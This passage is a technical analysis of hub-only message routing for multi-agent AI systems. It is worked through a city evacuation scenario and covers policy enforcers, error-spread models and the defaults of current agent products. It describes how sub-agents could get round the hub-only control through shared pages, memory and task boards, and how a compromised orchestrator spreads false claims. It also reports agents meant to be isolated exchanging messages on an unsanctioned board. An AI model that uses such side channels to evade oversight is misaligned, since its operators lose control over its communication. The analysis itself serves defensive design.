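Once the spawn record exists, three requirements in Sato's draft put the hub-only rule into effect. HUB-01 prohibits a hub-only agent from sending messages, state updates or coordination signals directly to a sibling. HUB-02 requires a policy check when an agent tries to change a sibling's protected object, and HUB-03 requires the enforcer to refuse direct messages.

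The enforcer keeps a table of the spawn records of all active sub-agents. When an agent tries to send a direct message, the enforcer looks up that agent's record and reads the hub-only setting. If the setting is `true`, the enforcer refuses the call without evaluating any policies.

This is faster and safer than a full policy check. A broad permit added for debugging has no effect on hub-only agents, because the enforcer refuses their messages before it checks the policies.

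HUB-03 also covers slightly more than HUB-01, because it applies to any direct message from a hub-only agent to another sub-agent. For example, the simulation agents for Districts 2 and 3 have different creators, so they are not siblings, and HUB-01's ban on direct messages does not clearly apply to them. Under HUB-03, the enforcer would still refuse direct messages between them.

The table has two gaps. First, agents that existed before the task have no spawn record. Sato does not specify what the enforcer should do when the sender has no entry, though refusing the message would be the cautious choice.

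The other gap appears after a restart, when the enforcer must rebuild the table from the audit record before any sub-agent may run. It must be able to find each agent by its session number, but the log entry for an agent's creation need not include that number. An implementer should add it, or recover it from the entry that the orchestration draft requires when an agent starts work.

### One refused message

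At 7:40, District 2's agent decides to send its buses over the bridge at 8:00 and tries to warn District 3's agent. District 2's agent has a general messaging tool, which it normally uses to report to the orchestrator.

The model's output names the tool and gives District 3's agent as the recipient. The software recognises the recipient as another sub-agent and sends the enforcer a request for the action `DirectSubAgentComm`, with both agents' session numbers and the type of content. The enforcer looks up District 2's agent, finds that it is hub-only and refuses. District 3's agent receives nothing. District 2's agent gets the error `HUB_ONLY_VIOLATION` as the tool's result, and the enforcer adds a signed event with the same name to the audit record. With invented values, it might look like this:

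```
{
  "event_type": "HUB_ONLY_VIOLATION",
  "session_id": "session-d2",
  "sacr_id": "spawn-record-d2",
  "target_session_id": "session-d3",
  "attempted_action": "DirectSubAgentComm",
  "detected_at": "2026-08-17T07:40:12Z",
  "gec_signature": "..."
}
```

Sato defines this event twice. Only one definition includes the time, and neither requires the message text. An operator could see from this entry that District 2 had tried to contact District 3, but not that the message was about the bridge.

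More seriously, Sato does not require the enforcer to tell the orchestrator about the blocked message. The orchestrator gets the warning only if District 2's agent responds to the error by resending the message to the orchestrator. An operator can make this more likely by including an instruction to do so in the error. If the agent doesn't resend the warning, the hub-only rule could lead to a traffic jam that the warning would have prevented.

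Repeated attempts to send direct messages might not attract attention either. In Sato's orchestration draft, the enforcer marks a task as at risk and notifies the agent's creator when policies have denied too many of the agent's requests. But the enforcer refuses direct messages without consulting any policy, so these refusals may not count towards the total.

It is also unclear whether District 2's agent may continue working. HUB-03 only requires the enforcer to refuse the message and record the attempt. Another rule in the delegation draft requires the enforcer to halt any agent that attempts an action outside its mandate, and all agents below that agent, until the human principal reauthorises the work. If `DirectSubAgentComm` is not in the agent's mandate, that rule seems to apply too. The enforcer would then halt District 2's agent twenty minutes before the buses leave, because the agent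 tried to send a sensible warning.

The milder reading is more plausible, since returning an error to an agent makes sense only if the agent is still running. An implementer should settle which reading applies before deployment, because the two have very different consequences in an emergency.

### Protecting a sibling's objects

District 2's agent could instead try to write its warning into District 3's route plan. The plan is what Sato (2026) calls a Sovereign Object, a record with defined states and rules about who may change it. Sato's *The Sovereign Object (SOV) for Agentic AI Systems* gives documents, bookings, contracts and financial instructions as examples of things an agent might act on.

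The policy that blocks this write is INV-17, which Sato calls "horizontal non-contamination". It is a Cedar forbid policy that applies to any agent trying to read an object, write to it or change its state. It blocks the request when all of these conditions hold:

- The object is in Zone A, the protected zone.
- The object belongs to a different mandate from the one the agent is using.
- The agent and the object are in the same cluster. A cluster forms once three agent sessions are working together, so an orchestrator with two sub-agents is enough.

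The "unless" clause allows an exception when a grant of access has been verified and logged, which the request must confirm with two separate values. In the accompanying text, Sato makes the cluster coordinator responsible for evaluating the grant beforehand.

District 3's route plan is in Zone A, it belongs to District 3's mandate, and the two districts are in the same cluster. Nobody has granted District 2 access, so the enforcer denies the write. The log entry is named `INV4_VIOLATION`, although INV-4 is the narrowing rule, which doesn't apply here. An investigator who searched the log for INV-17 would miss this entry.

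Operators may not remove this policy. To make removal detectable, Sato uses a hash, a short code computed from the full set of policies that changes if anyone alters them. An outside party can detect a change by comparing the enforcer's hash with the expected one, but the change goes unnoticed if nobody checks.

The policy as printed has several problems. The most dangerous is that Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error, and looking up a value missing from the request produces one. If the enforcer leaves out the confirmation of a grant because no grant exists, Cedar ignores the forbid, and any broad permit would let District 2 change District 3's plan. To avoid this, the enforcer must always supply both values and set them to `false` when there is no grant.

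The policy may also block the orchestrator. Sato's text refers to siblings, but the code only compares mandates. The orchestrator has a different mandate from District 2's agent and belongs to the same cluster, so on a literal reading it needs a recorded grant before it can read District 2's route plan. It would still receive the agent's messages and a notice when the work is finished. But the orchestrator is supposed to compare the districts' plans, so an implementer would need to add an exception for it or routinely issue the grants.

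Agents could also lose access to their own objects. When a coordinator moves computing budget between two agents, both receive new mandates with new numbers. Sato does not mention updating the numbers stored with their objects. If the stored numbers stay the same, INV-17 will treat each agent's existing work as another agent's.

Finally, INV-17 never uses the hub-only setting, although HUB-02 requires the enforcer to supply it, as `hub_only_active`, every time a hub-only agent tries to change an object. One benefit is that an agent with permission to send direct messages still cannot touch its siblings' protected objects. Operators can still use the setting in policies they write themselves.

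### What counts as Zone B

Zone B is Sato's name for the area outside INV-17, where the operator's own policies apply. The delegation draft does not define either zone. According to a summary of an earlier version held by the IETF, the draft on Sovereign Objects specifies the boundary between them.

In the delegation draft, Sato recommends storing data as a Zone B attachment to an existing object if it needs no governed state, human escalation, mandate or audit trail of its own. A photo of a damaged road attached to a route plan would probably qualify. But elsewhere Sato writes of "Zone B objects", as though a whole object could be in Zone B, and the code for INV-17 assigns each object to a single zone. It is therefore unclear whether a photo attached to a Zone A plan has the plan's protection.

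Cedar denies requests by default, so Zone B is not automatically open. But an operator could easily add a permit for all district agents to read and write a shared page of notes, without thinking of it as a way to communicate. District 2's agent could then leave its warning there for District 3's agent. INV-17 would not apply, and the check on the hub-only setting would not run because neither agent would have sent a direct message.

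An operator could close this route with a policy that uses the `hub_only_active` value to forbid hub-only agents from reading or writing each other's notes. The policy would need an exception for agents that are also hubs, since District 2's agent has to read the notes of its own simulation agents.

The choice of zone also weakens the ban on removing INV-17. An operator who cannot delete the policy can still put an object in Zone B, where the policy has no effect. Sato acknowledges this and requires operators to use Zone A wherever interference between agents would be "a governance failure". The operator decides which objects meet that description, and the hash of the policies would not reveal a mistake because the policies would be unchanged.

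## What hub-only routing does not prevent

Even if the enforcer blocks every message between district agents, the evacuation could still go wrong in two ways. If the orchestrator has wrong information, it can pass the error to all five districts at once. The district agents can also exchange information through any file, list or store of notes that they share.

### A model of how errors spread

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts epidemic models to describe how a false claim, such as "the bridge is closed", spreads through a team of agents. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

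The model has three ingredients:

- ***A*** is a table of who reads whom. The entry *a*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if agent *j*'s output goes into agent *i*'s context, and 0 otherwise.
- **β** is the probability that an agent adopts the claim after reading one output that relies on it.
- **δ** is the probability that an agent drops the claim in a given round, for example after checking a source.

If *s*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*, then in the next round:

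*s*<sub>i</sub>(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) *s*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) + (1 − *s*<sub>i</sub>(*t*)) [1 − ∏<sub>j</sub> (1 − β *a*<sub>ij</sub> *s*<sub>j</sub>(*t*))]

The first term covers agents that keep the claim. The second covers agents that pick it up from at least one of the agents they read. While few agents have adopted the claim, a simpler linear formula is a good approximation:

**s**(*t*+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)*I* + β*A*) **s**(*t*)

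Here **s** lists the probabilities for all the agents, and *I* is the identity matrix. Each round multiplies **s** by the same matrix, so after many rounds the error changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(*A*) per round. The spectral radius ρ(*A*) is the size of the largest eigenvalue of *A* and reflects how strongly the network feeds a signal back into itself. The error grows if βρ(*A*) > δ.

A star with *n* sub-agents has a spectral radius of √*n*, and a full mesh of the same agents has a spectral radius of *n*. Here is how the evacuation would behave with illustrative values of β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3:

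| Network | ρ | βρ | Factor per round | Long-run effect on an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2.24 | 0.224 | 0.92 | Halves about every 9 rounds |
| Star, plus a one-way channel from District 2 to District 3 | 2.33 | 0.233 | 0.93 | Halves about every 10 rounds |
| Star, plus a two-way link between them | 2.51 | 0.251 | 0.95 | Halves about every 14 rounds |
| Full mesh | 5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Doubles about every 4 rounds |

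With these values, errors shrink in the star, and they still shrink, but more slowly, with one sibling link. Any two sibling links would also keep the system below the threshold. Three might push it over, depending on which districts they join, and four always would. An operator who approved exceptions one at a time could therefore cross the threshold without making any single decision that looked risky.

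### What the measurements show

The star damps errors in this example only because δ is fairly large compared with β. Xie and colleagues' measurements give little sign that this happens in practice. They ran teams of five agents for five rounds, 20 times per network, and looked for the values of β and δ that best matched the spread:

| Network | β | δ | ρ | βρ | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
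| Star (a hub and four others) | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98.2% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92.0% |

The best fit for the star had no damping, and the claim reached every agent. If β were also 0.67 in the evacuation, errors would die out only if δ exceeded 1.5, which is impossible because δ is a probability.

However, the zero comes partly from how the experiment worked. The researchers used a random, meaningless codeword instead of a false claim, so agents couldn't check it against a source and had no obvious reason to drop it. Once every agent in a run had repeated the codeword, the researchers counted them all as infected for the remaining rounds, which ruled out later recovery. The fit also set two parameters from only four comparisons between predicted and observed averages. These figures show how fast a harmless codeword spreads,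 which doesn't tell us whether agents would correct a false road report.

The researchers also fitted the model to attacks that used meaningful false claims, on teams built with LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks that use a star. One set of LangGraph runs gave β = 0.47 and δ = 0, and another gave β = 0.42 and δ = 0.08. CrewAI gave β = 0.22 and δ = 0.02. These teams had four agents, so ρ was about 1.73, and all three fits were well above the threshold. None of the fitted stars showed damping, although it is mathematically possible in a star.

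The threshold is also an unreliable guide. A one-way chain has no loops, so its spectral radius is 0 and the model predicts that errors will die out, yet the codeword reached 92% of the chain. The spectral radius describes long-run growth, but an error can reach every agent in a chain without returning to an earlier one. Xie and colleagues call their indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

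The worked example probably overstates the star's advantage too, because it uses the same β for every network. In the codeword experiment, β was almost twice as high in the star as in the mesh. This nearly cancelled the benefit of the star's smaller spectral radius, so βρ was 1.34 for the star and 1.48 for the mesh.

Where an error starts seems to matter more. In another experiment, the researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice in one agent's instructions. When they gave it to the hub, it infected 100% of agents in both LangGraph and CrewAI. When they gave it to a sub-agent, it infected 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. One agent is 25% of a team of four, so these low rates suggest that even the sub-agent with the notice often didn't act on it.

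The model uses one β for all agents, so it can't easily account for this difference. An orchestrator may be less willing to believe its sub-agents than they are to believe it. If β<sub>up</sub> is the probability that the orchestrator adopts a sub-agent's claim, and β<sub>down</sub> is the probability that a sub-agent adopts the orchestrator's claim, errors in the five-district star grow if √(5 β<sub>up</sub> β<sub>down</sub>) > δ. With δ = 0.3 and β<sub>down</sub> = 0.9, errors die out only if the orchestrator adopts fewer than 2% of the false claims it reads. Even if the orchestrator is skeptical enough to contain the districts' errors, the districts can still adopt errors that it makes itself.

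### When the orchestrator is wrong

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn that an orchestrator's weaknesses can become the whole system's. If it divides the task badly or chooses the wrong specialist, every sub-agent's work suffers. The sub-agents usually can't catch the mistake, because they don't see the full task. For example, if the orchestrator sends Districts 1 and 3 down the same narrow road, neither district's agent can see the conflict from its own instructions, and the hub-only rule prevents the two agents from comparing theirs.

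Orchestrator mistakes appear to be common. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) analysed failures in systems for research, programming, web browsing and document search. It attributed most of the failures to the orchestrator and only 32.4% to the agents that carried out the steps. This doesn't show that a team without an orchestrator would fail less often, since some agent would still have to make the plan. Orchestrator mistakes can also be hard to notice. *OrchestraBench* (2026) notes that when an orchestrator sends a task to the wrong agent, the answer may still look plausible.

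An orchestrator can also distort a correct report by passing it on in different words. Reid and colleagues describe a power cut in which one agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "fixed" and tells residents that power is back. They all switch on their appliances and cause a second blackout. In the evacuation, District 2's agent might report that the bridge is passable, having checked only whether ambulances can cross. The orchestrator could then tell District 3 that the bridge is open to buses.

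Sending everything through one agent also removes any backup route. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which researchers introduced faults into messages between agents. Flat teams still completed 53% of their tasks, while hierarchical teams and chains completed about 3%. The flat teams did better because evidence could arrive by another path.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that hierarchies coped best with faulty agents. The results may differ because the faults were different. An orchestrator with several answers to the same question can reject a bad one, but it can't recover a report that never arrives. If District 2's only warning about the bridge gets lost on its way to the orchestrator, a direct message to District 3 might still save the plan.

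The orchestrator may also reveal information that an operator wanted to keep separate. Reid and colleagues note that agents can leak sensitive data while doing their jobs correctly if nothing limits how they use what they know. An orchestrator that receives medical details about District 2's evacuees might copy them into instructions for District 3, and the hub-only rule would allow both messages.

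### A compromised orchestrator

In the orchestration draft, Sato discusses the "Hub Compromise Blast Radius", meaning the damage an attacker could do by taking over an orchestrator. The draft sets out three defences:

- **Limits on authority:** The narrowing rule stops the orchestrator from handing out authority it doesn't have.
- **A fixed plan:** The enforcer records the plan when the mission starts and rejects any assignment that doesn't belong to it.
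- **A protected status record:** Only the enforcer can write to the record of the mission's progress, so the orchestrator can't edit it to hide a problem.

Sato concludes that the damage stays within the mission's scope unless the attacker also controls the enforcer. This limit is useful because an attacker who took over the evacuation orchestrator couldn't use it to run the agency's other operations. But the evacuation's scope covers all five districts, and the enforcer can't determine whether a permitted message is true, so a compromised orchestrator could send every district a false report that the bridge was clear.

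The fixed plan also helps only if the orchestrator had not been compromised when it wrote the plan. If an attacker takes over the orchestrator before then, the enforcer will record the attacker's plan and protect it from changes.

The status record has a similar weakness. The enforcer can mark District 2's route as at risk, but it sends the alert to the agent directly above it, the orchestrator. A compromised orchestrator could dismiss the alert. The record would still show the problem, but a person might learn of it only by reading the record. Operators can reduce this risk by also sending these alerts to a human.

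A compromised sub-agent could also interfere with the orchestrator without breaking the hub-only rule. Sato lets sub-agents declare that their tasks are at risk, which makes the agent above them reconsider the plan. A policy check stops a false alarm from changing the plan by itself, but the draft doesn't limit how many alarms an agent can raise. District 4's agent could keep the orchestrator busy with false alarms while the other districts waited for instructions. As with the number of sub-agents, Sato leaves rate limits to operators for now.

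### One place to check

A reasonable reply to these concerns is that if one agent is so important, the operator knows where to put most of the testing and security. Reid and colleagues recommend especially thorough testing for any agent that has no backup. A hub also makes a system easier to follow. *InconLens* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing inconsistent behaviour in agent systems, explains that an orchestrator's messages compactly summarise what the whole team is doing.

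How a team handles messages can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. Xie and colleagues attacked the LangGraph and CrewAI teams with false claims presented as company policy or urgent security warnings. The attacks succeeded in 98–100% of LangGraph runs but only 32–52% of CrewAI runs, depending on the task and the type of claim. Both teams were star networks, so the shape of the network can't explain the difference.

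The researchers then added software that checks messages before delivery. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the software returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence. For uncertain claims, the researchers tested three policies:

- **Speed** passes uncertain claims on with a warning tag.
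- **Balanced** verifies uncertain claims from influential agents, such as hubs, and tags the rest.
- **Strict** verifies every uncertain claim.

In the LangGraph star, the researchers ran each policy 120 times against false claims presented as company policy. The final output was free of the false claim in 58.3% of runs with Speed, 85.8% with Balanced and 85.0% with Strict. Balanced, which concentrates on influential agents, therefore worked as well as Strict, which verifies everything. This supports the argument for having one place to check. However, both used about 38,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per successful run, possibly because nearly all the uncertain claims in a star come from the hub anyway.

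The advantage also varied with the attack. When the false claims looked like security warnings, all three policies protected 76.7% of runs, so adding verification to the warning tags gave no extra protection.

Having something outside the agents do the checking seems to matter. When the researchers asked agents to review their own messages before sending them, only 0.8% of LangGraph runs avoided the false claim, for either type of attack. The system also has to act on what it finds. In a separate test, the researchers kept the checks but removed the software's ability to block or return messages, and only 3.1% of runs avoided the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no protection.

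Xie and colleagues also tested a guard that is especially relevant to the hub-only rule. It checked whether each handoff between agents followed an allowed route, but not what the message claimed. Against policy-style claims in LangGraph, it kept the false claim out of the final output in 90% of runs, but none of those runs produced a usable result. They adapted the guard from another design, so the original might do better, but the result suggests that checking routes is a poor substitute for checking claims.

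Checks also need to happen early. In one of the team workflows, an intervention at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds of work based on the false claim, compared with 3.9 rounds for an intervention at step 6. An evacuation orchestrator should verify a report about the bridge before five districts build plans around it.

The orchestrator also needs something to compare the report with. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) found 78 traces (records of individual runs), or 53.1% of the total, in which the orchestrator accepted a single result without cross-checking it. In one, the orchestrator planned four searches, ran none and answered from presumed prior knowledge. This suggests the category also includes orchestrators that never requested evidence.

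Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model can share blind spots, so their agreement may be falsely reassuring. If District 2's agent misreads a road report, an orchestrator that uses the same model might misread it the same way, so a traffic sensor would be a better check.

The case for checking messages in one place is therefore strong when independent evidence is available and an outside check can stop a bad message before the orchestrator forwards it. It also depends on the information passing through the orchestrator, which may not happen if the districts share files.

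### Communication without messages

In Xie and colleagues' model, *A* records whose output enters whose context, however it gets there. They treat one team as a mesh because all its agents read the same conversation history. If all five district agents can read and write a shared incident page, they also form a mesh, even if the enforcer blocks every direct message. In the worked example, the shared page would raise the spectral radius from 2.24 to 5, and errors would grow instead of dying out.

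Several common features can create indirect channels like this:

- **Shared files:** These include the shared folders and pages of notes described earlier.
- **Shared memory:** Agents save notes in a common store, and the software adds relevant notes to other agents' contexts. If the store outlasts the task, it can pass a mistake to agents that the orchestrator creates the next day.
- **Task boards:** Agents use a common list to claim jobs and report progress. A comment on a job can contain the same text as a direct message.

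The software may distribute shared text automatically. *Token Coherence* (2026) reports that when a shared document changes in frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI, the orchestrator puts the entire new version into the next prompt of every agent that might need it. This complies with hub-only routing, but an orchestrator can forward the new version without checking what changed.

Shared documents can also spread hostile instructions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that hostile content in shared items reached 60–80% of agents across up to eight handoffs. An agent reading a file may not know who wrote a particular line, so that line can be harder to judge than a message from a named sender.

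Operators can't assume that agents are isolated just because they were meant to be. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026.

An operator can look for indirect channels by listing everything that agents share, along with who can write to it and who can read it. District 2 has an indirect channel to District 3 if it can write something that District 3 reads. For the evacuation, the list might look like this:

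| Shared item | Who writes | Who reads | Sibling links created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road map from the agency | Agency staff | All five districts | 0 |
| Notes on the shared bridge | Districts 2 and 3 | Districts 2 and 3 | 1 |
| Shelter booking list | All five districts | All five districts | 10 |
| Incident page | All five districts | All five districts | 10 |

The operator shouldn't necessarily close all of these. The booking list lets District 3's agent see that District 2 has taken 40 places at a shelter, which helps prevent the double booking described earlier. If each entry contains only a district, a shelter and a number, it has little room for a false explanation or a planted instruction. Two agents could still invent a code, but an error is much less likely to spread through the list by accident. The incident page creates the same number of links but accepts any text, so it needs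 more protection.

Access rules help only with the operations they cover. A rule that stops District 2 from overwriting District 3's plan doesn't stop District 3 from reading District 2's notes, and Sato's ban on touching a sibling's protected objects doesn't extend to Zone B. For free text, an operator could give each district a page that only it and the orchestrator can read, or run the same checks on shared pages as on messages. Recording who wrote each entry and clearing shared memory when the task ends would also help.

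Some information will still pass between sub-agents outside the hub. If District 2's buses fill the bridge, District 3's agent can see the queue on a traffic camera. An operator could block this only by taking away the camera, which District 3's agent needs to plan a safe route.

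## How current agent products set and relax the default

Sato's draft makes hub-only communication the default and treats direct messages as exceptions. Among current products, some give sub-agents no way to message each other, one gives every agent a messaging tool, and in another, whether sub-agents can message each other depends on whether they have names. None documents a ready-made setting that lets the agents for Districts 2 and 3 message each other and nobody else, which the evacuation might need.

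These products change from month to month. Unless another date appears, the details below come from documentation available in early December 2026.

### Sub-agents as functions

The simplest way to get hub-only communication is to make each sub-agent a function that the orchestrator calls. In Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from AWS, developers do this by adding the sub-agents to the orchestrator's list of tools, a pattern called "agents as tools". The researcher agent in Strands Agents' *Multi-agent patterns* has only one tool, for fetching web pages, so it cannot contact any other agent.

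Strands also has a graph pattern, in which the developer sets the connections between agents in advance, and a swarm pattern, in which agents hand work to each other with no fixed structure. The developer chooses the pattern in code, so an orchestrator can't change its own star into a swarm partway through a task. But the patterns can nest, so one of the orchestrator's "tools" could contain a swarm.

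A developer could also give District 2's agent a tool that calls District 3's agent. This wouldn't quite be a direct channel, because each call in this pattern starts a new conversation, with no record of the buses District 3's agent had already scheduled.

Google's open-source framework Genkit builds a similar star. According to Genkit's *Multi-agent delegation*, the developer lists the sub-agents an orchestrator may use, and Genkit gives the orchestrator one delegation tool for each. The sub-agents get no such tools unless the developer adds them. However, the `historyLength` option automatically forwards the orchestrator's most recent messages to some sub-agents. If those messages include District 2's latest report, District 3's agent may receive it without the orchestrator choosing to pass it on.

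Treating sub-agents as functions also lets the operator's own code run the calls. In Microsoft's *Implement hub-and-spoke orchestration*, a training unit for its Foundry service, the developer's program runs each sub-agent that the orchestrator's model requests. This design gives an operator an obvious place to log, check or refuse each exchange. The unit's examples use GPT-4o, so they are a poor guide to Foundry's newest features.

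### A messaging tool for every agent

OpenAI takes nearly the opposite approach in the beta multi-agent feature of its Responses API, the interface developers use to run its models. When a developer sets `multi_agent.enabled` to `true` in a request, the orchestrator, named `/root`, can create a tree of sub-agents. Every agent in the tree can create agents, send messages, assign further work, wait for updates, interrupt other agents and list the whole team.

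OpenAI doesn't explicitly say that siblings can message each other, but its documentation strongly suggests they can. `send_message` works on any existing agent, `list_agents` returns the full tree, and OpenAI documents no option that limits either to an agent's creator. The list also includes each agent's last task message, so District 3's agent could learn about District 2's assignment without receiving a message.

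OpenAI automatically adds instructions telling sub-agents how to use these actions, and developers can't edit or remove them. A developer can add a further instruction, such as "send messages only to `/root`", but the hub-only rule then exists only in a prompt. OpenAI's servers carry out the messaging actions, so the operator's enforcer can't refuse a message. Calls to the developer's own functions go through the developer's program, so an operator who needs a firm hub-only rule with these models could leave the multi-agent feature off and run each sub-agent as a function instead.

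The log is also of limited use because the API's output shows each message's author and recipient, but the text is encrypted. The emergency agency could see that District 2's agent had written to District 3's, but it couldn't tell whether the message was about the bridge or check the claim in it.

### Names and teams in Claude Code

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sub-agents normally run in the background with a reduced set of tools. That set includes `SendMessage`, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. To message a sibling, a sub-agent needs its name or ID. Claude can name sub-agents in sessions that start with the agent teams feature turned on. In other sessions, a sub-agent would usually have the messaging tool but no sibling's name or ID.

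When a sub-agent starts, Claude Code gives it a list of the other named agents, which Anthropic calls a "sibling roster". The list doesn't update, so if the orchestrator creates District 2's agent before District 3's, only District 3's agent will have the other's name. District 2's agent would learn District 3's name only if District 3's agent wrote first or the orchestrator supplied it.

A direct message can also change where results go. If District 2's agent messages District 3's agent after it has finished, Claude Code starts District 3's agent again. In an interactive session, the new result goes to District 2's agent instead of the orchestrator. The orchestrator could then still be using District 3's old plan while District 2's agent uses the new one.

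Agent teams allow much more open communication. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes the feature as experimental and off by default. A user or administrator turns it on by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_EXPERIMENTAL_AGENT_TEAMS` to `1`. After that, most sub-agents that Claude names in an interactive session start as teammates, and any teammate can message any other. Claude can name sub-agents on its own initiative, so a team can form without anyone requesting or confirming it. In unattended sessions, named agents remain ordinary sub-agents, but they can still message each other.

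Once a team exists, it is difficult to stop one member from sending messages. An operator can normally remove `SendMessage` from a sub-agent by adding it to the agent's `disallowedTools` list, but Claude Code ignores that entry if Claude launches the agent as a teammate in the default display mode.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides which actions need a person's approval. It also reviews each message between agents and can block it before delivery. It treats a claim that the user has approved something as untrusted. This helps against an agent that tries to use another's authority, but there is no reason to think the classifier could detect a false report about a bridge.

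Messaging between a user's separate Claude Code sessions is on by default and has finer controls. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* lists three settings for incoming messages: accept, hold and refuse. With "hold", Claude Code withholds a message until a person approves it or a later settings change releases it. Anthropic documents no equivalent for sibling sub-agents within one session, where holding messages might be a good way to try out a new direct channel.

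### Setting up OpenClaw for the evacuation

OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI assistants, has the strictest hub-only default of these products. If the agency used it for the evacuation, each district agent could create simulation agents, but those could not create agents of their own. The settings below come from OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*.

1. The operator sets the limits in a configuration file. The orchestrator is at depth 0, the district agents at depth 1 and the simulation agents at depth 2.

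```json5
{
  agents: {
    defaults: {
      subagents: {
        maxSpawnDepth: 2,
        maxChildrenPerAgent: 5,
      },
    },
  },
}
```

2. The orchestrator calls `sessions_spawn` once for each district. It can have five active sub-agents, so it couldn't add a sixth until one had finished. Sato's draft has no such cap.

3. OpenClaw works out each agent's tools. It applies the operator's general tool settings first, and then a separate set of restrictions for sub-agents. If the general settings allow all the tools below, the result is:

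| Tool | Orchestrator | District agents | Simulation agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sessions_send` (message another session) | Yes | No | No |
| `sessions_spawn` (create a sub-agent) | Yes | Yes | No |
| `sessions_list` and `sessions_history` (find and read sessions) | Yes | Yes | No |

4. At 7:40, District 2's agent wants to warn District 3's agent about the bridge. It has no tool for sending the message, so OpenClaw has no call to refuse or log.

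5. District 2's agent finishes its work and reports to the orchestrator, which can decide to tell District 3.

OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* states that the operator can't undo step 3 by adding an ordinary entry for `sessions_send` to a list of allowed tools. OpenClaw applies the restriction again on every turn, including when an old session resumes.

Step 5 has an important drawback, because sub-agents report when they finish. District 2's agent may have no way to send an urgent warning, even to the orchestrator, while it is working. The orchestrator might find the problem if it reads the agent's session history. For the evacuation, the operator should probably give each district agent a short task, such as choosing a route, and a separate task for the shelters. The orchestrator would then learn about the bridge before the district agent started on the shelters.

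District agents can also read session histories so that they can manage their simulation agents. A setting in OpenClaw's *session tool* (February 2026) controls which sessions an agent can see, and by default it covers only the agent's own tree. A wider setting might let District 2's agent read District 3's work even though it can't send messages. If the districts don't need simulation agents, a depth limit of 1 removes these tools from the district agents.

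In the February version, sub-agents lost their session tools by default, but operators could configure this. Sub-agents also couldn't create other sub-agents. Now they can nest five levels deep, but operators can no longer change the messaging restriction. A separate setting, `tools.agentToAgent`, controlled access between agents that the operator had configured individually, and it does not override the current restriction on sub-agents.

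### The defaults side by side

The manuals are undated, so the last column gives the month when each entry was current and, where possible, the newest version or model named in the manual.

| System | Can siblings message each other by default? | Who can change this? | Can the operator allow only one pair or one kind of message? | What enforces the limit? | What does the log show? | Current in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
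| OpenAI multi-agent | Apparently yes, once the feature is on | The developer, by turning off the whole feature | No | Only prompts | Sender and recipient, with encrypted text | Dec 2026 (GPT-6.2) |
| Claude Code sub-agents | Only if they have an address, usually a name | The operator controls the tools, and Claude chooses the names | Yes, with a custom script | Tool lists and scripts | Transcripts, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days by default | Dec 2026 (v2.1.314) |
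| Claude Code agent teams | No, because teams are off. Once on, yes | A user or administrator | No setting for pairs, but auto mode can block individual messages | The on/off setting, plus the classifier in auto mode | Transcripts and temporary mailbox files | Dec 2026 (v2.1.296) |
| OpenClaw sub-agents | No | Nobody, through ordinary allow settings | No | A tool restriction that OpenClaw reapplies every turn | Session transcripts | Dec 2026 |
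| Strands, agents as tools | No | The developer, in code | A graph can connect one pair | The tools and connections in the code | Whatever the developer records | Dec 2026 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Genkit delegation | No | The developer, in code | The developer can let one sub-agent delegate to another | Delegation tools | Delegations, as tool calls in the orchestrator's output | Dec 2026 |

### One switch or one pair

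A system-wide switch would open all 10 links between sibling agents in the evacuation, though coordinating the bridge needs only one. If the orchestrator creates a sixth district agent, five more links open without anyone deciding to open them. Permission for one pair still opens only one link as the team grows, which also gives errors fewer ways to spread.

Switches that relax the default also tend to turn on other features. OpenAI's lets agents interrupt each other, and Anthropic's adds a task list that teammates can share. An operator who wants only a short exchange about a bridge has to accept these features too.

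Claude Code offers a way to build something narrower. The operator can attach a hook, which is a script that runs before a tool call and can block it. Anthropic gives an example that stops an agent from changing a database. The same method could limit District 2's agent to two recipients, the orchestrator (`main`) and District 3's agent:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
TO=$(jq -r '.tool_input.to // empty')
case "$TO" in
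  main|district-3) exit 0 ;;
  *) echo "Blocked: send this to main instead" >&2
     exit 2 ;;
esac
```

The operator would set this script to run before every use of `SendMessage` by District 2's agent. If the agent tries to write to District 4, the script exits with code 2, Claude Code blocks the message, and the agent sees the suggestion to contact the orchestrator. The script could also log each attempt and check the text, for example to allow only messages that name a road and a time. District 3's agent would need a similar script to limit its replies to District 2 and the orchestrator.

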